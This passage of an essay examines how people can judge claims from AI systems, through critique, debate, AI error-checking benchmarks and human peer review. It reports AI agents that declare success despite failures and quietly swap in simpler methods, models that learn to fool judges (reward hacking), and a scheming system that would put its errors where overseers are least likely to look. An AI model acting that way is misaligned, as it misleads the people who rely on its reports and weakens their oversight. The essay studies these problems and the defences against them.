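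Most of the improvement in mathematics therefore came from seeing the answers. Critiques helped more on an English test with a smaller model, where they raised accuracy from 59 to 67 per cent. Wen and colleagues also tested whether judging a critique of a critique is easier still. When people checked one another's work, each extra layer improved accuracy, but when they checked the AI model's work, the last layer slightly reduced it.

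One weakness of critique is that whoever writes it decides what the person judging the claim looks at. In a very small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a machine-learning paper using one AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Because the trial covered only one paper, it can't show whether the range narrowed because the critique helped people see the paper accurately or because it led all four to the same opinion.

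The other weakness is that the person must be able to confirm the error. The manager can look up a payload. But if the critic objects that the whole report is based on a wrong idea of how cities adopt new technology, the manager again faces a claim that only an expert can assess, and the system that wrote the report will probably produce a fluent reply.

### Debate

Debate lets the system reply and gives its critic another turn. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. It works as follows:

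1. Someone asks a question with two possible answers, and each of two equally capable models defends one of them.
2. The models argue for several rounds, and each tries to expose errors in the other's case.
3. A judge, who may know much less than either model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. If the purpose is training, the winner receives a reward, so the models learn to argue in ways that win.

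The method works only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. In the depot case, the model defending vans would attack the weakest step in the drone forecast, perhaps the claim that batteries will become four times lighter. The other model would defend that claim, and its opponent would attack the weakest part of the defence. If this continues until they disagree about something the manager can look up, the manager can settle the debate without assessing the rest of the report. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that theorists have shown that a limited judge can check complex claims this way with much less effort than working out the answer alone.

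Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When the debaters had no extra text, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly.

Two recent experiments tested debate on groups that included people with mistaken beliefs. Both compared it with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. The participants judged claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 single-adviser sessions, and could question the models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,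 but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for several versions of the experiment. The questions were about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters.

| Experiment | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
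| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but the single adviser did not. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, when the adviser argued for a wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one, it changed that person's mind about half the time. Hearing the other side as well made this somewhat less likely.

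The judges' confidence was also a useful sign of whether they were right. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 61 per cent of the people who judged alone after reading a debate were right. Among those who were at least 75 per cent confident, 74 per cent were right. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve the results, whereas combining separate votes gave the best results.

But 57.6 per cent is not much better than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. People could have done far better by asking an AI system and believing its answer. Carro and colleagues put the same questions to five other commercial models, which got 85 to 93 per cent right before they were shown any debate. The single adviser did badly because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer in half the sessions, which an ordinary AI system would not do.

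On questions like these, deferring to a good model would have worked better than judging a debate. Debate is more useful when people have no record showing that a model is reliable, or suspect that it is dishonest. Researchers can score debates only on questions with known answers, so nobody can directly test whether the same gains carry over to twenty-year forecasts.

### When persuasive arguments hide flaws

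One objection to debate is that it rewards persuasion, and a persuasive argument can be wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories. Two AI debaters each accused a different suspect, only one of whom was guilty. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick. That side kept returning to an early claim, padded its case, used technical-sounding jargon or relied on a logical fallacy. Each of 369 people then judged one debate.

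The tricks moved people's verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, and they were used for innocent suspects as often as for guilty ones. The experiment may overstate the danger, for two reasons. Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged when they added a trick, so they did not test how well tricks work when an opponent can respond. In a real debate, an opponent could tell the judge that a paragraph of jargon had no content.

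Training can teach models such tricks without anyone intending it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker AI model as the judge. In early runs the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer solved this. The judge then stayed about as good at recognising correct answers throughout training, whereas a model trained without a critic learned to fool it. But arguments about untestable claims tend to be complicated, and 150 words may be too few to explain what is wrong with them.

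A subtler problem arises when a dishonest debater builds an argument from hundreds of plausible steps, at least one of which is false, and nobody can find the flaw. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which step fails, so the judge will see a detailed case from one side and a vague complaint from the other.

The best reply so far is prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025. One model breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true, without having to find the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, provided the argument is stable, which roughly means that slightly different estimates would not change the conclusion. Many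 careful arguments are probably stable, but a forecast that multiplies together twenty uncertain guesses may not be.

Judging these claims will probably get harder as AI systems get stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which a weaker player supervised a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but in all four games oversight became less likely to succeed as the stronger player improved.

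### Research on AI safety

AI safety researchers may soon have to judge many such claims quickly. If AI systems do most of the work to make AI more capable while people do all the work to make it safe, safety will fall behind. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, therefore wants AI systems to do alignment research too. He argues that evaluation is easier than generation, so people can recognise good alignment research even if they could not have produced it quickly enough, or at all.

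Wentworth's replies to the general principle, described earlier, apply here too. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, gives a more specific answer in an essay on automating alignment research. He thinks Leike's principle holds well for some alignment research and less well for the rest, and he distinguishes three kinds of work by how people can evaluate it.

Research is easiest to judge when it aims to move a number up or down, such as how often a model cheats on its tests. What Carlsmith calls normal science is harder to judge. Researchers run experiments, interpret the results and test the predictions that follow. Much alignment research is like this, including work on what happens inside a model when it answers a question. The hardest kind to judge is conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal methods such as mathematical proof help much, and people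 can only think and argue. Examples are an overall strategy for making very capable AI safe, or an account of how such a system might go wrong, written before anyone has built one.

Whether an idea counts as conceptual research depends on how people can check it, not on how much thought went into it. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that astronomers could test, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research. An idea can also change category. Debate was a purely conceptual proposal in 2018, when models were too weak to try it properly, but researchers now test it on hundreds of people.

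Carlsmith is optimistic about automating the kinds of work that people can test. Scientists have a good record of judging experimental work, and they can run experiments on AI models more easily than on brains or economies. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to learn to tell good research from bad, because they want AI systems to do biology and to improve AI itself. The first systems would only have to match the best human researchers, whose work people already evaluate.

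Carlsmith is less confident about conceptual research, because people have a weak record of judging it. Philosophers still disagree about questions that are thousands of years old, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing work in their field is any good. This counts against Leike's principle, since people would agree more often if good conceptual research were easy to recognise. However, anyone who believes that people could solve the alignment problem without AI must also believe that people would recognise a solution. Carlsmith replies that people usually know their colleagues are trying to do good work, and that it may be harder to know this about an AI system.

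Carlsmith proposes starting with work that people can test. Large numbers of AI researchers could run experiments on critique, debate and methods for seeing what goes on inside a model. If the experiments produced better ways to evaluate arguments, people could use them to judge conceptual research. How much this would achieve is uncertain. He doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split the work into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate the research.

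One critic replied that Carlsmith had drawn the line in the wrong place, because normal science also depends on conceptual work. The critic had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb their chemical messengers, and found that some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. The critic argued that the shorter figure was actually the time the chemicals take to drift out of the gap between cells. Repeating both experiments would only have produced the same two numbers, so someone had to suspect that one experiment was measuring the wrong thing.

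Carlsmith answered that once a person or an AI system suggests such a mistake, scientists can probably test the suggestion. The critic agreed that people can usually check a mistake that an AI system reports. But if someone asks whether a paper is missing anything important and the system says no, there is nothing to check. Carlsmith thought that other sciences would have the same problem, so companies would have reasons to work on it. The critic roughly accepted that, but expected that a solution might require AI systems very different from today's, and that present arguments could be wrong about those systems.

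Another commenter was more pessimistic about the human judges and argued that a bad idea in philosophy can survive indefinitely, whereas supporters of continental drift in geology could keep collecting evidence until almost nobody could deny it. The bad idea's supporters can even rise to senior positions and hire others who agree with them. If so, Goldman's advice to look at credentials and agreement is least useful in the fields where novices have little else to judge by.

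### If the system has a reason to mislead

The AI systems discussed so far have been fallible but not hostile. Carlsmith also considers scheming, in which a system seeks power for its own ends and deliberately sabotages or holds back safety research. This makes evaluation harder because a scheming system can put its errors where people are least likely to look, while some honest mistakes will occur where people can see them.

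If an AI system is scheming, its track record, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence, becomes much less useful. The system could answer correctly every question that people can check and mislead them only on the ones they can't. Debate might also become less reliable. Carro and colleagues used the same model for both debaters, as is common. If that model were scheming, both copies might leave out the same information, and the judge might not notice because they would still argue vigorously about everything else.

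Carlsmith sees three ways to get useful safety research despite this risk. Developers could use systems that have no long-term goals and so no reason to scheme. They could find ways to detect and prevent scheming, for example by examining what happens inside a model. As a temporary and dangerous last resort, they could use work from a system they do not trust, but only if they can check it thoroughly without relying on the system's honesty. That would favour repeatable experiments and machine-checkable proofs, and conceptual research would be the hardest to accept.

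## How well do AI systems check scientific work?

In May 2025 the best AI system in a widely cited test found about a fifth of the serious errors in a set of published papers. By late 2026 the best systems were finding 70 to 90 per cent of the errors in similar tests. Most of these errors had a clear right answer, such as a false step in a proof or a wrong number in a table. AI systems are less reliable when they have to revise their conclusions about experimental evidence. A panel of AI checkers is also much less reliable than its size suggests.

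### The SPOT benchmark

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Son, Hong and colleagues built the SPOT test from 83 papers in ten fields. The papers contained 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged, 59 of which led to published corrections and 32 to retractions. Each model received the full text and figures and had to list every error with its location.

OpenAI's o3 did best. It found 21.1 per cent of the known errors (its recall), and 6.1 per cent of the errors it alleged matched a known error (its precision). Someone using o3 would therefore have read about 16 alleged errors for each match. Only one of the other nine models found more than 6 per cent of the known errors.

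Nie and colleagues still cited SPOT's figures in October 2026 as evidence that AI checkers have low precision. But SPOT probably understated precision even in 2025, because Son and colleagues counted every alleged error outside their list as false. They looked at some of these and thought it very unlikely that any were genuine. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), however, people examined 316 mistakes that an AI checker had alleged in 60 published AI papers, and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2 per cent. That is more than four genuine mistakes per paper, and people considered about a third of them substantive. If the SPOT papers were at all similar, some of the alleged errors counted as false were genuine.

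### Newer tests

Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into segments and uses more computing time on the harder ones. A separate agent examines each segment with access to the whole paper. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested it on 29 errors in equations and proofs from the SPOT benchmark, all from mathematics and computer science. The tool found 26 (89.7 per cent), while the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 in a single attempt without the tool.

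AI checkers have improved since 2025, but by less than the difference between 21 and 90 per cent. The 21 per cent is o3's score across every kind of error in SPOT, including duplicated images, of which it found none. o3 was already much better on equations and proofs, where it found 62.6 per cent of the errors in at least one of four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also graded more generously, accepting any description that was logically equivalent to the known error. They don't report precision for this test, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

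A survey of authors gives a rough idea of how accurate Google's AI feedback tool is. Google offered the tool to people submitting papers to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, and 857 of them answered questions afterwards. More than 90 per cent called the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56 per cent at STOC and 65 per cent at ICML said it was mostly or entirely factual. Authors know their papers and can quickly dismiss a mistaken criticism, so they may find a tool helpful even if it is often wrong. A referee would need longer to dismiss the same criticism.

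Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested twelve AI reviewers. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a changed sign in a minor term of a formula, to blatant, such as a citation that reversed the cited paper's conclusion. One reviewer was the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which looks up cited papers and checks calculations with separate software. For some of the twelve reviewers, the table gives the share of planted errors each one found.

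| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The choice of model made a difference of about 50 percentage points when the prompt simply asked for a referee report. A detailed, 978-line prompt made the weaker models much better. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from AI conferences, found almost nothing. Readers therefore learn very little from being told that "AI" has reviewed a paper unless they also know which model was used and what instructions it was given.

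For most of the reviewers, fewer than 10 per cent of the criticisms they made of unaltered papers were clearly wrong. Criticisms of the mathematics were wrong much more often, 30 per cent of the time in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning.

Zubeldia and colleagues did not test whether the reviewers notice missing controls, inadequate experiments or a lack of novelty, because there are generally no agreed correct answers for such judgements. A system could find every wrong number in a paper about the delivery vans and still miss that the engineers never tuned the rival software.

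### How OSVERIFY works

A referee who sees too many false alarms will stop reading them, and a filter that is too strict will throw away good work. OSVERIFY, which Nie and colleagues developed at Stanford, tries to avoid both problems by giving the search for errors and the judgement of each error to separate components. It takes a proposed solution to a problem and works as follows:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts and each part into two again, unless a part is too short to divide. With the whole solution, this gives up to seven pieces.
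2. An error proposer examines each piece, with the full solution in view, and lists anything that might be wrong.
3. An error validator takes one alleged error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or fatal. It repeats this judgement 16 times.
4. Each alleged error gets a score, which is the share of the 16 judgements that called it fatal. OSVERIFY rejects the solution if any score reaches a set threshold.

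In a proof of the guarantee for the delivery vans, the proposer might flag a misspelt variable and the assumption that every trip is as long as the return trip. The validator should classify the misspelling as minor. The assumption is fatal if the theorem is supposed to cover one-way streets, but it is not an error if the theorem excludes them.

The threshold controls how readily the filter discards solutions. Nie and colleagues set a limit on the false rejection rate, the share of valid solutions that the filter discards, and then try to discard as many invalid ones as possible. This makes sense when valid solutions are rare and discarding one could mean missing a discovery.

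OSVERIFY left people with 46 per cent fewer invalid solutions to review than a simpler method, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and the filter counts the votes. That figure is an average across three sets of mathematics problems, with the false rejection rate limited to 5 per cent. Training the validator on examples of fatal and harmless errors raised the reduction to 57 per cent. Increasing the simpler method's votes from 16 to 64 hardly helped, presumably because the model kept making the same misjudgements.

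The design relies on an alleged error being easier to judge than a whole solution. The comparison described earlier supports this, since a model scored 0.90 on alleged errors and 0.68 on whole solutions. But the comparison is not quite fair, because people labelled the solutions while another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the errors. Some of the 0.90 may reflect agreement between the two models. The reductions in review work are better evidence because they are based on labels that human experts gave or confirmed.

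The tests probably understate what current models could do, because Nie and colleagues deliberately used two weak models from 2025 to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. In other ways the results may be too favourable. The researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions they were testing. The research-level set also has only 35 valid solutions, so a 5 per cent limit allows just one false rejection, and the true rate could easily be higher. But when they repeated the test on competition problems with a threshold chosen from separate solutions, the filter discarded 4 per cent of the valid solutions and 77.6 per cent of the invalid ones.

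With stronger models, OSVERIFY has also found errors in real research. It reported mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes, but human experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still held after correction. OSVERIFY also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. The draft's human readers had missed the mistake, and so had other AI systems in 12 rounds of review.

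Nie and colleagues then paired OSVERIFY with an AI system that solves mathematical problems. The two systems proved three conjectures in the Langlands program, a large body of theory linking number theory to other areas of mathematics. They did not use a proof assistant, and experts later confirmed the proofs. These successes show that OSVERIFY can find errors that careful readers miss, but they don't establish its error rate on research papers, because Nie and colleagues do not report how many false alarms it raised.

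### How many reviews a filter saves

Nie and colleagues' formula, introduced earlier, shows how much reviewing a filter saves. Take again the expert who could find a result unaided in 400 hours and needs 20 hours for each review, with one candidate in a hundred valid. If a filter discards 90 per cent of the invalid candidates and wrongly discards 5 per cent of the valid ones, the number of reviews per valid result is

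$$1 + \frac{0.99 \times 0.10}{0.01 \times 0.95} \approx 11.4$$

or about 228 hours of work. The table compares this with having no filter and with filters that discard fewer of the invalid candidates.

| True rejection rate | Reviews per valid result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 2,000 |
| 62.3% | 40 | 806 |
| 82% | 20 | about 400 |
| 90% | 11.4 | 228 |

OSVERIFY achieved the 62.3 per cent on research-level problems with a trained validator. A filter that good would save the expert almost 1,200 hours of reviewing, but finding the result without the AI system would still be quicker, at 400 hours. To break even, the filter would have to discard about 82 per cent of the invalid candidates. The 62.3 per cent filter would also break even if the AI system produced better candidates, with about 2 per cent of them valid.

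The calculation assumes every review takes 20 hours. But the invalid candidates that pass the filter are those with errors that an AI model missed or did not classify as fatal. People may also take longer to find these errors, and may miss more of them.

### Agents that ignore their own results

OSVERIFY reads a finished argument. Checking an empirical claim can also involve running an experiment or reanalysing the data, and a checker that does this must accept unexpected results.

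In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks such as identifying the chemicals in a solution. They then had a model label the steps in some of the runs (619, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). The agent ignored evidence at least once in 68 per cent of the labelled runs and made a claim without testing it in 53 per cent. It revised a belief because a result contradicted it in only 26 per cent.

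The last figure sounds worse than it is, because an agent whose first guess was right had nothing to revise. The models were also fairly old, and one, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, used a better test and found a similar weakness in newer agents. They altered the data behind each question about gene activity in single cells. One version kept the evidence for the correct answer, another removed it, and a third reversed it to support a different answer. An agent that uses the data should notice when the evidence is missing and change its answer when the evidence is reversed.

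Agents running Claude models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the original data, but they also answered 83 per cent correctly with no data. They gave the right answer and also responded properly to both changes only 41 per cent of the time. In one run, an agent had to name the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels. The researchers had deleted that gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing but still gave it as the answer because it was "the only option left".

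A biologist whose data contradicted the textbook answer, PECAM1, might reasonably suspect the data, but should say so. If an agent answers from memory when asked to check whether a published finding holds up in new data, it will confirm the finding whatever the data show. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names so that the agents could not rely on memory, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent. The agents could therefore read the data, but often relied on what they already knew when the names were visible.

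*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (November 2026) found that agents in a simulated laboratory often repaired a faulty system without working out what had caused the fault, even though they had usually collected enough evidence to identify it. The agents reliably revised their hypotheses when shown one piece of evidence at a time. They could also pick the decisive observation out of a full record once they were told what to expect from each possible cause, but they could not work this out themselves.

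If that is the main difficulty, better procedures may help. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that requires an agent to state how strongly it believes each hypothesis and to tie every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. Agents that followed it both raised and lowered their confidence in hypotheses, while an agent that only planned its work never explicitly revised a belief.

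### Learning to pass the check

An AI system can also produce work that passes a check but is wrong. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents attempt four machine-learning research projects from idea to finished paper. Three failed, and the agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures. In one project, the program ran out of time after 1 per cent of its training, and the agent replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler one that would finish. The simpler method would have passed a check that covered only whether the code ran.

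Training can strengthen this habit. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that models learn to exploit whatever earns a reward instead of improving. The same could happen if developers trained a system to write papers that an AI reviewer approves. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, every reviewer except Skepthical missed more than 70 per cent of the misrepresented citations in astrophysics. A system trained to satisfy one of those reviewers would gain little from citing papers accurately.

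Repeated attempts can have the same effect without any training. Suppose a checker rejects 90 per cent of invalid proofs, and an AI system keeps trying to prove a false theorem until something passes. If the checker's mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next, fifty attempts have a 99.5 per cent chance of producing at least one invalid proof that passes. The system that proved the Langlands conjectures also used OSVERIFY's verdicts while searching for a proof, which is a good reason experts had to confirm the results.

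### Nine judges, two votes

Agreement among several AI checkers, as among human experts, means little if they make the same mistakes, and AI models tend to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1 per cent of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. The panel as a whole was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member.

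A standard formula from survey statistics converts a panel of *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The errors of Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so the models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

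Better models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers to a question. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies made little difference.

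Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had little in common with those of small, freely downloadable ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, weaker models also make more mistakes, and the mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the three strongest models alone, at 93.3 per cent.

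Using different checkers helps more when they search for errors than when they vote, because only one of them has to find a real error. In SPOT, GPT-4.1 found 44 per cent of the duplicated figures in four attempts, while o3, the best model overall, found none. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared the planted errors found by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a group of cheaper models. Of the errors that at least one of the three found, only about 32 per cent were found by all three, so an editor who used just one would have missed errors that the others found.

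However, false alarms also add up. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, a model lists ten possible problems per run, and each list has a one-in-ten chance of including a critical error. Someone would have to read about 100 alleged problems to find one critical error. A validator like OSVERIFY's could do much of this reading, though it might make the same mistakes as the proposers.

### Checking the checkers

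Researchers often use AI models to decide whether other AI models are right, which Liu, Li and colleagues describe as "AI evaluating AI, with no external ground truth". Tests of how well AI checks scientific work are partly open to the same criticism. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decided whether Zubeldia and colleagues' reviewers had found the planted errors, and a person checked these decisions for only one paper. Using AI judges has little effect on the reliability of the detection rates, because the researchers knew where the errors were, but it is a bigger problem for false alarms in mathematics. Skepthical's own mathematics component decided which criticisms were false, so Skepthical's low rate of false alarms may partly result from the system judging its own work.

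An AI checker can consult something outside the model, such as a cited paper, a calculation or a measurement, instead of relying only on what the model already knows. Skepthical has to open the cited papers, and it caught 47 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had access to the same papers but never opened one, and it caught 27 per cent at most. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, opening the papers gave no clear advantage.

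People share mistakes too, as the mathematicians who accepted Kempe's faulty proof did. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same questions about sentences are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, which is better than nine models but far short of ten. Even these figures may favour people, because the "correct" answer to each question was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Any mistake that most people made counted as correct, and the models lost marks for avoiding it. A human referee should still add some independence to a panel of AI models, though much less if the referee asks one of those models to write the report.

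## How reliable are the human judges?

Human judges miss many errors and often disagree with one another. In a trial at a medical journal, reviewers found about three of the nine serious errors in each test paper. When two committees at a large AI conference judged the same papers, each rejected about half the papers the other accepted. AI can make people better judges, but it can also lead them to approve its answers without checking them.

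### Errors that reviewers miss

To test 607 of its reviewers, the BMJ, a British medical journal, sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method inserted by researchers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Two of the three groups of reviewers received training, but it made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

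The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, where the method of assigning patients to treatments is not truly random. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, but fewer than 40 per cent of the others did, even though this flaw could invalidate the whole trial.

Journals usually send a paper to more than one reviewer. If each finds 29 per cent of the major errors, independently of the others, three reviewers will together find 64 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. The best AI reviewers described earlier found roughly 60 to 80 per cent of planted errors, but on different papers with different errors, so the figures are not directly comparable.

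A structured task seems to help more than general training. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers learned to use an online tool that took them through a checklist of what a clinical trial report should contain. They spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. However, noticing that a paper leaves something out is easier than noticing that its method is wrong.

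### Two committees, one paper

In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 10 per cent of its submissions to two independent committees, without telling the reviewers. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) compared the committees' decisions on 882 papers with the decisions expected if both had accepted the same share of papers at random.

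| | Actual committees | Random committees |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on which the two disagreed | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 14.9% | 22.7% |

The committees did better than chance, but not by much. They agreed least about the best work. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, and only three were on both lists.

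Most of these disagreements were probably about whether a paper was interesting enough rather than whether it was correct. The conference planned to accept any paper that either committee had accepted, unless it had a fatal flaw, and it rejected only four for that reason. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Many of the other papers were borderline, and counting near misses as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23 to 16 per cent.

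The first version of the experiment, in 2014, gave a similar result, with disagreement on 25.9 per cent of 166 papers. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the disagreement rate at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, from its public review scores. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 were between 20 and 25 per cent, with no clear trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The model underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment, so the true rates at ICLR may be somewhat higher.

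An older experiment raises more doubt about whether reviewers can recognise errors. As *Publishing Without Journals (2026)* recounts, the psychologists Peters and Ceci took twelve published articles, replaced the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented, low-status ones, and sent the articles back to the journals that had printed them. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". Either the original reviewers had missed real flaws, or the new ones saw flaws that were not there, perhaps because they expected less of unknown institutions. The experiment cannot show which, because every article had a new affiliation.

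Reviewers also differ in what they notice. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)*, 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper only 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent for two AI reviewers. A single human review is therefore a poor guide to what the next reviewer will say, which is a good reason to ask several people.

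### Published findings that fail to replicate

Replication studies test claims that have already passed peer review. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences (2026)* reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. On the usual measure, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, 49.3 per cent of the papers replicated. Bad luck is unlikely to explain most of the failures, because a typical replication had a more than 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported. The median effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications.

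The replication rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent across thirteen measures of success. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, shows that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to determine whether a finding replicated. Methods that combine the two studies and correct for bias found evidence of some effect in 59 to 81 per cent of cases, but its size was usually much closer to the replication's result than to the original's. Many of the original papers therefore probably exaggerated a real effect, and their reviewers accepted the exaggerated result.

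The reviewers could not rerun the studies, so it is hard to blame them for all of this. But people can often tell which findings are weak. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), two groups of human forecasters in the same project had 76 and 78 per cent success in predicting whether claims would replicate. Three automated methods were not consistently effective. The project began in 2019, so these results are weak evidence about current AI. But Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that in the last round of a newer competition, in August 2026, only eight of 15 automated systems beat a forecast that used no information about the claims.

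Experts can get different results from the same data. For each of 100 papers, one project asked at least five analysts to each test the paper's claim in whatever way they thought reasonable. About 74 per cent of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34 per cent came close to the original figure. So if a single expert reanalyses an AI system's data and gets a different number, that does not show that the system made a mistake.

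Other errors go unnoticed because nobody looks for them. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tried to reproduce the results of articles published in *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2 per cent from the final data, but only 28.4 per cent from the raw data, because they could not reconstruct how the original researchers had cleaned and selected it. Current AI agents could do much of this work if researchers published their data and code.

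### Papers written by AI

Reviewers accepted machine-written papers long before language models. In 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 papers, mostly from conference proceedings, after a researcher showed that SCIgen, a program students had written as a joke, had generated them. The papers were nonsense, and anyone who read them carefully would have noticed.

Papers by current AI systems are much harder to dismiss. Ding and colleagues note that some are good enough to be judged at workshops, which are smaller and less selective than main conferences. In 2025 the developers of The AI Scientist-v2 submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop with the organisers' agreement. One received scores high enough for acceptance, and the developers then withdrew it as planned. The scores show that the paper looked like acceptable workshop research, but they are weak evidence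 that it was correct, because reviewers miss many errors.

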